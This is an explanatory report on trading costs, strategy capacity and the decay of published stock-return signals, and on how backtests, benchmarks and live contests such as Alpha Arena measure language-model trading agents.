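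*Trading Costs*, a later version by Frazzini, Israel and Moskowitz (2018), extends the data to $1.7 trillion of trades in 21 markets and again finds costs about a tenth of earlier estimates. According to Swedroe's *Trading Cost Truths*, the data run from August 1998 to June 2016 and come from AQR Capital Management, where the authors worked. Institutional Investor's *AQR Investor Worries Over Trading Costs May Be Overblown* reports that the authors also used their model to predict the trading costs of two index funds, run by Vanguard and BlackRock, and said the predictions were accurate. This is some evidence that the low costs are not unique to AQR, at least for index funds.

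### The same portfolio at $2 billion and $33.5 billion

Korajczyk and Sadka (2004), in *Are Momentum Profits Robust to Trading Costs?*, found that momentum strategies could carry much less money. They studied long-only strategies, which buy past winners without betting against losers, using New York Stock Exchange shares from 1967 to 1999. In their main strategy, an investor ranks shares each month by their return over 11 months, waits a month, then buys the top tenth and holds them for three months.

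The fund's extra return disappeared at about $200 million if it put equal amounts into every share, at $2 to $3 billion if it weighted shares by market value, and at about $5 billion if it favoured easily traded shares. That last version made its largest profit at a fund size of around $2.5 billion, half its capacity, as expected when cost per dollar rises linearly rather than as a square root. All these amounts are in 1999 terms and exclude what momentum investors were already trading.

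These figures aren't fully comparable with the $52 billion above, because that strategy also bets against losers. Frazzini and colleagues compared the two sets of cost estimates directly by applying them to the same long-only momentum portfolio. The break-even size was around $2 billion with Korajczyk and Sadka's costs and $33.5 billion with AQR's, a difference of almost 17 times that comes entirely from the cost estimates.

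Korajczyk and Sadka estimated trading costs from public records of all trades between 1993 and 1997, including those by people in a hurry or with private information, which tend to move prices more. Their method also implicitly assumed that a fund does all its monthly trading within half an hour, or even in a single trade. Their cost curves were straight or bent upwards, which exaggerates the cost of large orders if the square-root rule is right. They thought their capacity figures were probably too small, partly because a sample of real institutions had paid less than their model predicted.

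So the larger figure is probably closer to the truth for a skilled and patient trader, but it is less clear how many investors can trade like AQR. By value, about 97% of the trades in the 2012 data were in large companies. Goyal and colleagues point out that the 2018 data cover only 20.9% of US shares, although those make up 71.8% of the market's value. They argue that such costs do not generalize to all shares.

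A firm may also have low costs because it picks trades that are cheap to make. Frazzini and colleagues checked this using the first trades in new accounts that had to follow a benchmark, where the manager had little choice. These trades cost 14.7 basis points, compared with 14.1 for the other trades in accounts that could not bet against shares. But the reported statistics imply a standard error of about 8 basis points, so the check could easily have missed a large difference.

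Applying Korajczyk and Sadka's cost estimates to the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies, gives a capacity of $785 billion, but investors already had over $4 trillion in the index or in funds benchmarked against it. This suggests the older estimates are too high for big investors. The argument is not conclusive, because many people buy an index to get the market's return and may not care whether any extra return is left.

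A strategy's capacity depends on how the fund weights its holdings as well as on its trading costs. In Korajczyk and Sadka's results, moving from equal weights to weights that favour easily traded shares raised capacity from $200 million to $5 billion under the same cost assumptions. Frazzini and colleagues used an optimizer to reduce each portfolio's trading costs while limiting how far its returns could differ from the original's. In their analysis of US returns back to 1926, this raised the capacity of value from $190 billion to $486 billion and that of momentum from $66 billion to almost $100 billion.

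These gains are predictions, because nobody traded the redesigned portfolios. The optimizer favoured shares with the lowest predicted impact, so it would tend to pick the ones whose costs the model underestimates. The redesigned portfolios' returns also differed from those of the originals by about 2% a year, twice the intended limit.

### What real mutual funds earned

Evidence from mutual funds is much less encouraging. Research Affiliates' *The Incredible Shrinking Factor Return* (2017), by Arnott, Kalesnik and Wu, compares the theoretical returns of several strategies from 1991 to 2016 with the returns of funds that followed them. Investors got half or less of the theoretical return on the value strategy. Momentum earned about 6% a year in theory and essentially nothing in real funds.

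Patton and Weller reached a similar conclusion with a method that allows for differences between funds. They estimated the return for each unit of exposure to a strategy, both for portfolios of shares on paper and for 4,267 US mutual funds before fees. The funds earned less than the paper portfolios by more than seven percentage points a year for momentum, 2.6 to 4.1 points for value and almost nothing for size. The true gaps may be larger, because funds that are good at carrying out a strategy are likely to use it more.

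This is good evidence against assuming that a typical fund can earn the return momentum shows on paper, but weaker evidence about trading costs. Half of the momentum gap came from the funds' inability to bet against shares. The rest, about 3.7 points, is close to the 3.5% that Frazzini and colleagues estimated for a $3.7 billion momentum fund. The match may be a coincidence, since the two studies cover different periods and Patton and Weller's gap includes more than trading costs. Patton and Weller also link around half of the average gap to funds that departed from the textbook strategies in ways that did not improve their returns. Still, the two sides may disagree less about trading costs than about who is trading and what those traders are allowed to do.

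Patton and Weller also found that strategies became more expensive to carry out when money flowed into mutual funds. This offset the long-term fall in bid-ask spreads. A cost estimate based on spreads alone therefore becomes less accurate as more money follows the same strategies. But their method can't estimate capacity, because the data only cover funds at the sizes and exposures they chose.

Both sides have a financial interest in the answer. Frazzini and Israel worked at AQR, and Moskowitz was a paid consultant to the firm in 2012 and listed it as an affiliation by 2018. AQR had run momentum funds since 2009, so it benefits if investors believe that momentum can carry a lot of money. Research Affiliates promotes competing strategies, including the trademarked Fundamental Index, and benefits if investors doubt the alternatives. Its later article in the same series, *Can Momentum Investing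 Be Saved?* (Advisor Perspectives, 2017), argued that momentum could probably work after costs if funds avoided crowded trades, sold in time and skipped shares that had been rising for too long. Patton and Weller were at Duke University, and Korajczyk and Sadka also worked at universities.

### Small trials and fixed strategies

A small live trial provides very little information about a strategy's capacity. The invented strategy earns 5.4% with $10 million and has a capacity of $900 million. Another strategy could earn the same 5.4% with $10 million but have a capacity of about $17 billion, if it earned 5.5% before impact. With $900 million invested, the invented strategy would earn nothing, while the other would earn more than 4%.

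Running the trial for longer is impractical. At $10 million, market impact costs the first strategy about 0.63 percentage points a year. Suppose its annual returns have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Even someone who knew that the return before impact was 6% would need about 1,000 years of results before the shortfall reached two standard errors.

Records of individual trades are more informative, because a price has less time to move for other reasons during a trade than during a year. They are still noisy. Frazzini and colleagues' cost model, fitted to millions of orders, explained only about 7% of the variation in cost. Records of small orders also can't show what large ones would cost, and this limits even good results from the small accounts that people have given AI traders.

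Evaluators can also make a strategy look worse than it is if they take one designed for free trading and subtract the costs, because a sensible manager would adapt the strategy to those costs. In Frazzini and colleagues' simulation of a US fund that started with $100 million in 1980, the original momentum strategy cost 4.78% a year to trade and the redesigned one cost 2.14%, so more than half of the apparent loss came from not letting the strategy adjust. A fair test of an AI trading agent would charge it for each trade as it happens and show it the charges, so that it can trade less often or choose other shares. Some strategies will still fail. The redesign cut the cost of short-term reversal from 10.82% a year to 6.17%, which was still more than the strategy earned.

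## What happens to a trading signal after it is published

A fund's own orders limit what it can earn from a strategy, but other investors can also use up the opportunity by making the same trades. Academic studies of profitable trading patterns provide a good test of this, because each one reveals a pattern to everyone on a known date. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) followed 97 such patterns. On average, returns were 26% lower after the original study's data ended and 58% lower after publication.

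### Ninety-seven predictors in three periods

A predictor is a characteristic of a company or its shares that helps to forecast returns, such as momentum, value or a change in analysts' recommendations. McLean and Pontiff took their predictors from 80 peer-reviewed studies with statistically significant results. For each predictor, they sorted US shares every month and formed a portfolio that bought the fifth with the highest predicted returns and bet against the fifth with the lowest. They then divided each portfolio's returns into three periods.

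| Period | Average length | Average monthly return | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study's sample | 323 months | 0.582% | – |
| Gap between sample and publication | 56 months | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication, up to 2013 | 156 months | 0.264% | 58% |

The estimated falls come from the regression

R = α + β₁S + β₂P + error,

where R is a predictor's return in a given month, S is 1 during the gap and P is 1 after publication. Each predictor has its own α, so the regression compares it with its own earlier returns. The estimates are −0.150 for β₁ and −0.337 for β₂, which are 26% and 58% of 0.582. The simple averages in the table imply slightly different falls, of 31% and 55%.

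Researchers who try many characteristics will find some that predicted returns only by chance, which is known as overfitting. Such returns disappear in new data whether or not anybody reads the paper, so overfitting should already lower returns between the end of the original sample and publication. The 26% fall in that period is an upper bound on the effect of overfitting, because some investors see drafts and start trading before publication. McLean and Pontiff attribute the remaining 32 percentage points of the decline to investors who learned about the predictor from the publication and traded on it.

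Testing on fresh data is the standard precaution against overfitting. The regression estimates suggest that an analyst who tested the average predictor on data from the gap before publication would have found a return of about 0.43% a month, but the predictor earned only about 0.25% after publication. The test result would have been about three quarters too high because few people were using the signal during the gap.

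### Signs that investors traded on the papers

Trading records support this explanation. After adjusting for the general growth in trading, McLean and Pontiff found that volume in the predictors' shares was about 19% higher after publication than in the original sample. Investors also bet more heavily against shares that were overpriced according to the predictors. Both changes began during the gap, which suggests that some investors knew about the predictors before publication.

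The way the portfolios moved together also changed. Before publication, a predictor's returns rose and fell with those of other unpublished predictors (a coefficient of 0.75) and had almost no relation to those of published ones. After publication, the coefficients were about 0.07 for unpublished predictors and 0.64 for published ones. This is what we would expect if the same investors were moving money in and out of all the published strategies. Overfitting doesn't explain the change, because there is no reason for a chance pattern in old data to start moving with other published patterns.

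Differences in how far predictors fell are less informative. Predictors with higher original returns lost more after publication, perhaps because they attracted more investors. But nearly the same relationship appeared in the gap, and luck would also produce it, since the highest returns in any sample tend to contain the most luck. Predictors based only on prices and trading data also fell further than others, though the difference was not statistically significant.

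Some predictors are costly to trade against because they rely on small, volatile or rarely traded shares. These predictors earned more than others both before and after publication. Of five measures of trading cost, only the dollar value of trading was significantly related to how far returns fell after publication, and the fall was larger in heavily traded shares. Trading costs therefore help explain why some returns survive, but they explain less about the size of the decline.

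### Other explanations for the decline

Trading became cheaper and hedge funds grew over the same decades, so all predictors may have weakened together. McLean and Pontiff checked this by comparing published predictors with unpublished ones in the same month. The fall after publication was still 53%, but the fall between the end of a study's sample and its publication increased to 31%. That leaves about 22 points for publication instead of 32.

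*Anomalies across the globe* (Jacobs and Müller, 2018) extended the test to 241 predictors in 39 countries between 1980 and 2015. In the United States, with every share weighted equally, returns fell by 38% between the end of the original sample and publication, and by 62% after publication. None of the other 38 markets showed a reliable decline.

This seems to count against McLean and Pontiff's explanation, because foreign investors can read American journals too. It also counts against the view that the predictors were mostly luck. Researchers had found most of them in US data, yet in major foreign markets they earned about two thirds of the original US return even after the original samples had ended. Jacobs and Müller conclude that trading caused most of the US decline, including the part before publication, and that barriers kept investors from trading on the predictors as heavily in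 other markets. For example, betting against shares is generally harder outside the United States, and returns fell by about 0.15 percentage points a month more in countries where such bets are feasible.

Barriers are a plausible explanation, but Jacobs and Müller did not establish which ones matter. US returns still fell more than foreign returns when they compared only larger companies and predictors with similarly high original returns. In one such comparison, US returns fell by 76% to 82% and foreign returns by 25% to 38%.

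Estimates of overfitting vary widely. Jacobs and Müller cite work by Linnainmaa and Roberts on 36 predictors based on company accounts, whose returns were about 60% lower both before and after the original sample periods than during them. Nobody could have traded on a paper decades before its publication, so the lower returns in the earlier data look like overfitting. If all 97 predictors were like these, overfitting alone would explain the 58% fall. Chen and Zimmermann estimate the bias at 12%, which would leave 46 percentage points to be explained by publication. That figure is rough because the studies use different predictors and methods.

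In McLean and Pontiff's data, returns hardly fell in the first 12 months after the original samples ended. Lucky results should fail as soon as new data arrive, so this favours a lower estimate of luck's role. A year is a short period for such noisy returns, but together with the trading records this evidence makes a real reaction to publication likely, at least in the United States, though the size of that reaction is much less certain.

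### Signals from language models

A widely available language model can supply a finished trading signal, whereas an investor who reads about a predictor in a journal still has to build the strategy. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023, last revised October 2025), Lopez-Lira and Tang had GPT-4 judge whether about 159,000 headlines were good or bad for a company's share price. The headlines ran from October 2021 to May 2024, all after the model's training data ended. For news released overnight, the strategy bought shares with good news when the market opened, bet against shares with bad news, and closed its positions the same day. It earned 0.34% a day before costs, though only traders with very low costs could have profited from it.

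The strategy's Sharpe ratio fell steadily:

| Period | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 |
| 2022 | 3.68 |
| 2023 | 2.33 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 |

Lopez-Lira and Tang explain how adoption could cause this. In their theory, the market price is a weighted average of traders' estimates. As more traders use the same model, the price right after the news moves closer to the model's estimate, leaving less profit for anyone who trades on that estimate.

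They call the evidence suggestive, and it is weaker than McLean and Pontiff's. The standard error of a Sharpe ratio is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of years of data, so it is about 2 for the quarter in 2021 and 1.5 for the five months in 2024. The largest drop, from 6.54 to 3.68, came mostly before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, although hedge funds were already adopting generative AI that year. The study also has no equivalent of the unpublished predictors, so other changes in the market could have caused the decline.

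Adoption has probably not removed everything models can find. Lehner and Lopez-Lira (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule*, used twelve OpenAI models from 2021 to 2025 to extract information from public text from before each model's cutoff. That information still helped forecast later returns.

In *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, Meng and Chen (2026) estimate a more dramatic change, with AI cutting the time a signal takes to lose half its value from 5–7 years to 18 months. But they calculated this from assumptions about how many institutions use AI and how similar their systems are. Their tests use simulated data, so nobody has yet measured such a change.

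### Do agents with the same model trade alike?

Adoption erodes a signal fastest when the adopters make the same trades. If N agents have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent agents. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured a correlation of 0.70 between copies of a small Llama model. Ten copies were therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and 40 copies were worth hardly any more. Between different model families the correlation was 0.40, which makes ten agents worth about 2.2. These agents bet on the answers to general-knowledge questions, so the figures may be different for share prices.

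In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) collected daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks between February and November 2026. In calm markets, when all three models made a buy or sell call on the same stock, all three calls were buys 97% of the time. By Zhang's calculation, the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. This probably overstates how similarly they would trade, because the calculation leaves out days when any model recommended holding. More than a quarter of DeepSeek's calls were sells, and most of those must have come on days when at least one other model made no buy or sell call.

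More capable models may trade more alike. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's trading explained by the gap between price and true value. The remaining trading was more similar between more capable models, and having the same developer made no significant difference. In simulated markets, replacing random traders with language models brought prices closer to true value, which is good for the market but leaves less profit for each agent. When every agent read the same misleading commentary, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline.

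Even when a market's agents run on different models, most of the orders can come from one model family. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) simulated markets with five agents from each of three model families. Adding explanatory text to a layoff announcement raised the Mistral agents' share of orders from 17.5% to 57.4%, because they traded far more often while the others traded slightly less.

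Language-model agents can place the same orders while ignoring each other completely, because they share a model and read the same news. This can happen even if they herd less than human professionals, as they did in a study by Hansen and Lee that Li and Bandyopadhyay cite. Herding in that study means following other traders instead of one's own information.

There is little evidence from real markets. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, found no study that applied the standard measures of herding to live agent trading. Zhang cites a study in which orders for hard-to-analyse companies became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch, which is consistent with investors relying on the same models.

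### From one agent to ten thousand copies

Markets could already contain large numbers of similar agents. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a report by the brokerage Robinhood of more than 150,000 accounts for trading agents by September 2026. In the paper's simulation, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%.

Copies of an agent can make a signal unprofitable without causing a crash. Suppose a signal is worth 30 basis points in a share with a daily volatility of 2%, and one agent's order makes up 0.001% of the day's trading. That order alone barely moves the price. If 10,000 copies place the same order, they buy 10% of the day's volume, and under the square-root rule they pay an average of about 42 basis points extra. This is more than the signal is worth, so the copies lose money, even though a live trial of one agent would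 have shown a profit.

The same problem can occur outside trading. Suppose a travel agent built on a language model reliably finds a hotel deal that saves $100, and the hotel has 20 rooms at that price. If 1,000 copies of the agent look for the deal on the same evening, at most 20 will get it, and the average saving will be at most $2, even if the hotel never changes its prices.

Using models from different developers may help only a little. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 between GPT-4o, Llama and DeepSeek when they judged the outcomes of prediction markets. Ordinary test scores do not reveal these shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) points out that research on AI forecasting has focused on accuracy and neglected whether different models make the same errors.

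The number of copies of an agent matters more for some tasks than for others. One agent's score may be a reasonable guide to how well thousands of copies would fix bugs in different companies' software, because they can work without getting in each other's way. The score is a poor guide when the copies compete for the same mispriced share or cheap room.

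## Language models as traders: backtests and live accounts

Many backtests of language-model trading agents assume that every order goes through in full at the recorded closing price. This makes the agents look better than they are, but it wouldn't change their ranking if the error were the same for all of them. Xue (2026), in *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, tested whether the ranking changes by running 12 trading policies on identical prices under six sets of trading conditions. Simple rules took the top five places under near-ideal conditions in volatile markets, but language models took four of those places under the default conditions.

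### The same orders under six conditions

Five of Xue's policies used language models. The other seven were standard rules, such as buying and holding, following momentum or choosing at random. At each decision, a language model received recent prices and the state of its portfolio and gave every asset a score from −1 to 1. Shared software then turned the scores into orders. A generator produced prices for three kinds of market: calm, highly volatile, and prone to sudden jumps. In each run, a policy started with $100,000, traded two assets and made 12 decisions. Xue ran each policy on ten price paths for each kind of market.

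The generator divides time into intervals called bars, each with a high, a low, a closing price and a volume V. An order for q shares gets

q_fill = min(q, ρV),

where ρ is the largest share of the volume that one order may take. The software cancels the rest of the order. A buyer pays

close × (1 + spread/2 + s₀ + κ × q_fill/V + λ × (high − low)/close),

and for a seller the plus after the 1 becomes a minus. The fixed cost s₀ is 2 basis points, κ sets the market impact, and λ is 0.1 except under near-ideal conditions, which leave that term out. Commission adds 1 basis point.

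| Conditions | Delay | Largest share of volume | Spread | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-ideal | None | No limit | 0 | 0 |
| Default | 1 bar | 5% | 0 | 0.15 |
| Wide spread | 1 bar | 5% | 20 basis points | 0.15 |
| Slow | 3 bars | 5% | 0 | 0.15 |
| Low participation | 1 bar | 1% | 0 | 0.15 |
| Harsh | 3 bars | 1% | 20 basis points | 0.30 |

Suppose an agent buys 350 shares at $100 under the default conditions, in a bar with a volume of one million shares and a price range of 2%. The fixed cost is 2 basis points, market impact adds about half a basis point, and the price-range term adds 20. The agent pays about $79 in costs on the $35,000 order, and less than $2 of that is for market impact. At this account size, the experiment therefore mostly tests delay and ordinary costs. Even when the formula adds an impact cost to a large order, the next bar's price is the same as if the agent had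 not traded.

### How far the rankings changed

Xue compared the rankings with Kendall's tau. To calculate it, take every possible pair of policies. Let C be the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and D the number they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated ones. Twelve policies make 66 pairs. In calm markets, tau between the near-ideal and default rankings by Sharpe ratio was 0.82, so 60 pairs kept their order and six switched. In volatile markets, tau was 0.21, so 26 pairs switched.

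Of those 26 pairs, 21 matched a language model with a standard rule. The data are too noisy to show that language models handle trading costs better. The average Sharpe ratio of risk parity, the leading rule under near-ideal conditions, fell from 11.07 to 8.69, while that of GLM-5 rose from 9.22 to 9.59. But the 95% interval for risk parity's second score runs from 6.6 to 10.9, which includes the scores of all five language models. (The ratios are so high because Xue annualized returns from a very short test.) Xue suggests that some policies gained under the default conditions because those conditions blocked trades that would have lost money.

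The figure of 0.21 is uncertain. Its 95% interval, 0.00 to 0.52, overlaps with the interval for calm markets, 0.48 to 0.94. Part of the change also comes from the Sharpe ratio, which is hard to estimate from 12 returns. When Xue ranked the policies by total return instead, tau in volatile markets was 0.70. Agreement also rose with more assets, from 0.24 with two to 0.85 with ten, for a fixed set of 11 policies.

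A larger account did not change the ranking of the standard rules. Xue ran all seven with $30 million, enough for the volume limit to restrict between 33% and 95% of their trades. Tau in volatile markets was 0.81, the same as with $100,000. But this check excluded the language models, which were involved in most of the switches. Tau also measures only order, and the ranking may not change even if a limit costs every policy a lot of money.

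An evaluator can't correct a ranking by subtracting estimated costs afterwards. In Xue's data, the proportion of a policy's orders that went through and the price it paid for them explained less than 2% of the variation in the change in its rank. Language models may also make different decisions when their earlier orders go through differently. On a smaller set of nine policies, tau was 0.56 when Xue reused the models' original decisions under the default conditions and 0.44 when the models decided again. Random variation in their answers could explain some of that difference. Either way, the safest approach is to rerun the whole comparison under each set of conditions.

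### What published backtests report about costs

In *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 papers, 14 of which made claims that depended on trading costs. To meet the review's cost criterion, a paper had to state its commission and at least one other cost, such as the spread or market impact, for all its relevant experiments. None of the 14 did; seven gave partial information and seven gave none. One of the better papers, on a system called MarketSenseAI, deducted five basis points per trade.

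The costs can be large compared with the profits. Xu and colleagues cite Ye and colleagues, who reproduced TradingAgents, a system of language-model agents that play the staff of a trading firm. On five stocks over one year, its Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after. The standard error of a one-year Sharpe ratio is about 1, so even the higher figure is weak evidence that the system can make money. The drop is probably more reliable, because both figures presumably come from the same trades, but the published results aren't detailed enough to recalculate either ratio.

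Nor did any of the 14 papers fully document when each piece of information became available and when the resulting order went through. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured how much this timing can matter, using a simple rule that bought shares after good earnings headlines and bet against them after bad ones. The rule earned 32 basis points per trade when the backtest matched headlines to closing prices by date. Many of those headlines had come out after the market closed, so the rule was trading at prices from before the news. When Wang made it wait for the next opening price, it lost 6.7 basis points per trade.

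Researchers can also choose whichever settings give the best result. FinMem, a trading agent with several layers of memory, has a setting for how much risk it takes. According to Xu and colleagues, its developers chose the setting that earned the most during the test itself.

Xu and colleagues selected the papers to cover different designs, so their counts don't give a rate for the whole field. A missing description also doesn't prove that an experiment was wrong. But readers have to guess at the costs to judge whether any of these 14 systems would make money.

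### How a rising market flatters a test

Even after trading costs are deducted, an agent's return can come from the market's movement rather than from its choice of shares. Suppose an agent keeps half its money in an index fund and half in cash that earns nothing. If the market rises by 20% in a year, the agent gains 10% without picking any shares. If the market falls by 20% instead, the agent loses only 10% and appears to have beaten the market.

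Analysts separate these effects with a regression. Wang used

agent's return − risk-free rate = α + β₁M + β₂S + β₃G + β₄W + error,

where M is the market's return above the risk-free rate. S, G and W are the extra returns of small companies, growth companies and recent winners. The betas measure how strongly the agent's portfolio moves with each of these. Alpha is the return left over, which may come from skill in choosing shares or from luck.

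Wang ran six models on 56 large US stocks in three periods: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and most of 2026. Orders were filled at the next day's opening price, and trading costs included a square-root charge for market impact. In 91 runs, no alpha was statistically significant. In the median run, the market and the three style factors accounted for 78% of the return.

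The agents' results relative to the market mostly reflect how much cash they held. In 2022 a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost 18.6%. Each of the six models lost less on average, but they had only 44% of their money in stocks. In 2026 the same fund gained 12.1%, and no model averaged a gain of more than 8.1%. The agents also timed the 2020 crash badly. They had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak, 14% at its low and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

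The choice of stocks can also inflate test results. Wang's 56 companies are among the largest today, and many became large by doing well. Holding equal amounts of all 56 in 2020 would have earned 40.1%, compared with 17.2% for the index fund, so an agent that picked from this list at random would probably have seemed skilled.

The lack of significant alphas in single runs is only weak evidence that the agents had no skill. The standard error was about 7.2 percentage points a year, so an agent could beat the market by ten points a year without the result being statistically significant. The average alpha over all the runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, which suggests little or no skill. Wang also compared each purchase or sale with the same decision applied to a random stock from the same sector on the same day. The agents' decisions ranked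 at the 54th percentile on average, compared with the 50th expected from an agent with no skill.

These results may not apply to every trading agent, because the six models ranged from a small open model to mid-size commercial ones, had no tools, and saw only public prices and headlines. Wang did find that GPT-5.6 Luna's ratings of headlines helped slightly to predict the next day's returns, but the top-rated stocks changed so often that costs of 2.7 basis points on each purchase and sale would have removed the gain. Lopez-Lira and Tang similarly found that only traders with very low costs could profit from GPT-4's ratings.

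Many published tests can't separate skill from a rising market, because they cover a single short period. Xu and colleagues found ten papers that used real market prices and gave complete dates. In eight of them, the longest continuous test lasted less than a year.

### Scripted manipulation and a recorded order book

Two benchmarks make replays harder for the agent. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TraderBench*, altered past cryptocurrency prices to imitate manipulation. Agents traded on four versions of the same history:

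- the original prices
- prices with random noise and sudden jumps in volume
- prices with altered trends and false breakouts, in which a price seems to leave its usual range and then returns
- prices with false signals aimed at popular trading rules, such as buying when a short-term average rises above a long-term one.

In the main results, seven of the 12 models scored between 32 and 34 out of 100 on all four versions. Yuan and colleagues suspect that these models hardly traded, or simply bought and held, so their stable scores may come from ignoring prices rather than from coping well with false ones. Gemma 3 27B traded more actively and had the best score on the original prices, at 62.7, but its score fell to 34.2 when noise was added. A test on the original prices alone would have missed this weakness.

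GPT-4o scored 49.1 on the manipulated prices and 43.1 on the originals. This advantage would probably not last against an adaptive opponent, who would notice that the false signals were making GPT-4o money and try something else. An opponent trading against Gemma would do more of whatever was working. *TraderBench* chooses its manipulation in advance and applies the same manipulation to every agent, so it measures resistance to known tricks.

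*PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) made the trading more realistic. It uses order books recorded from Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade contracts that pay $1 if a real event happens and nothing if it doesn't. The benchmark covers four events from January 2026, with almost 300,000 trades, and charges the exchange's fees. An agent that accepts somebody else's offer on a contract priced at 50 cents pays a fee of 1.75 cents, or 3.5% of the price. If it makes its own offer and waits, the fee is about 0.44 cents, but the order may never go through.

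The benchmark puts the agent's order in a queue to decide whether it fills. Suppose 200 contracts are already waiting at 40 cents and the agent offers to buy another 100 at that price. The agent gets nothing until recorded trades have filled the 200 ahead of it. A backtest at closing prices would count all 100 as bought.

A small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, lost $110.62 of the $4,000 it had across the four events. An agent that traded at random lost $5.13, and a standard rule that bets on prices returning to their average made $66.68. The model traded 2,077 contracts, for which the fee formula gives a total of at most about $36, so most of the loss must have come from bad bets. Four events and one weak model are too little evidence for a conclusion about language models in general.

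The queue is realistic, but the other traders' orders are recorded, so they can't react to the agent. In a real market, another buyer might see the agent's order and offer 41 cents. Arora and Malpani list strategic interaction with other traders among the things they don't model.

### Live prices without real money

In a replay, a model may also remember how prices moved. When Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved in parts of 2022, its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements. Live trials avoid this problem because future prices don't exist yet.

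A live trial may not involve real trades. In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) gave 21 models live prices and news for 50 trading days between August and October 2025. Each model divided one simulated portfolio among 15 US stocks and funds, and another among contracts on Polymarket, a prediction market. The software filled the simulated trades at current prices, without fees or spreads. They justify this by assuming that the agents' trades would be too small to affect prices. That is reasonable for shares in Apple or Microsoft, but prediction markets can have few buyers and sellers, so even small trades may move prices there. Small trades also cost money in either market.

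All 21 models made money in the stock portfolio, with returns from 1.8% to 6.3%. Because every model gained, the market is a more likely explanation than skill. On Polymarket, 17 of the 21 lost money, with returns ranging from a 21% gain to a 58% loss. A model's performance in one market had almost no correlation with its performance in the other. Yu and colleagues argue that the models weren't guessing at random, because returns on Polymarket fell by about 2% when the researchers delayed the models' decisions by several days. In the stock portfolio, however, a two-day delay slightly improved the average return.

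Agent Market Arena, which Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025), describe in *When Agents Trade*, also combines live prices with simulated portfolios. It tested four agent designs with five language models each on Tesla, the drug company BioMarin, Bitcoin and Ethereum in August and September 2025. Each day an agent chose to buy, sell or hold, which the software recorded as w = 1, −1 or 0. Its return for the day was

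w × (today's price − yesterday's price) / yesterday's price.

The formula leaves out trading costs, so switching between buying and selling is free. An agent that switched every day would trade twice its capital each time. At five basis points of the amount traded, it would lose about 4% over 40 trading days. The formula also gives a return of zero for "hold", although the paper defines holding as keeping the current position.

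The paper concludes that agents consistently did better than buying and holding, but its results for Tesla contradict this. Holding the stock returned 46.9%, while the best agent returned 40.8% and some lost more than a quarter of their money. Agents did better in the other markets, particularly BioMarin, which fell by 6.9% while one design gained 23.7%. But that design had identical results with all five language models, so they amount to only one result.

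### Alpha Arena's real accounts

The AI lab Nof1 used real money in its contest, Alpha Arena. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the first season, in which six models each received $10,000 to trade on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange. They traded perpetual futures, contracts that let a trader bet much more than the account holds on a price rising or falling. Every two or three minutes, each model received prices and other numerical data, but no news, and decided what to do. The models paid real fees and traded with real people.

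The season ran from October 18 to November 3, 2025. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists these final balances, which Nof1's founder, Jay Zhang, shared.

| Model | Final balance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% |
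| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Together, the models lost almost 30% of the money. ForkLog notes that the contest's website showed worse figures. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* reports that GPT-5 lost 63%.

The ranking is poor evidence of which model trades best. Ross (2025) reports in *Zero alpha* that Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money around October 27. Ross simulated random trading in the same six cryptocurrencies with similar leverage, and about 10% of the runs did as well as the leading model. Soon after October 27, the market turned and all the models started losing money. If the season had ended a week earlier, two of them might have become known as good traders. Nof1 acknowledges that the season was short and lacked statistical rigour, and that small changes to the prompts had large effects on the models' behaviour.

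A real account provides evidence that a simulated one can't. Nof1 published the details of a trade in which Claude bought 0.62 bitcoins' worth of futures. The price was $107,982.50 when Claude received its data and $108,026 when the order went through. By Perold's measure, this is an execution cost of about 4 basis points, or $27, before fees. The position was worth about $67,000 but the account only $10,259, so Claude lost about 0.26% of its money to this cost. Forty such purchases would cost about a tenth of the account. One trade can't establish an average, but the same calculation for every trade in the season would show how much of the losses came from trading costs and how much from bad decisions.

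The second contest, Season 1.5, moved to US stocks. *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a student project that uses the contest's data, lists eight models with $10,000 each and gives November 20, 2025 as the official start date. The podcast Limitless put the total at $320,000, which would be enough for four such accounts per model.

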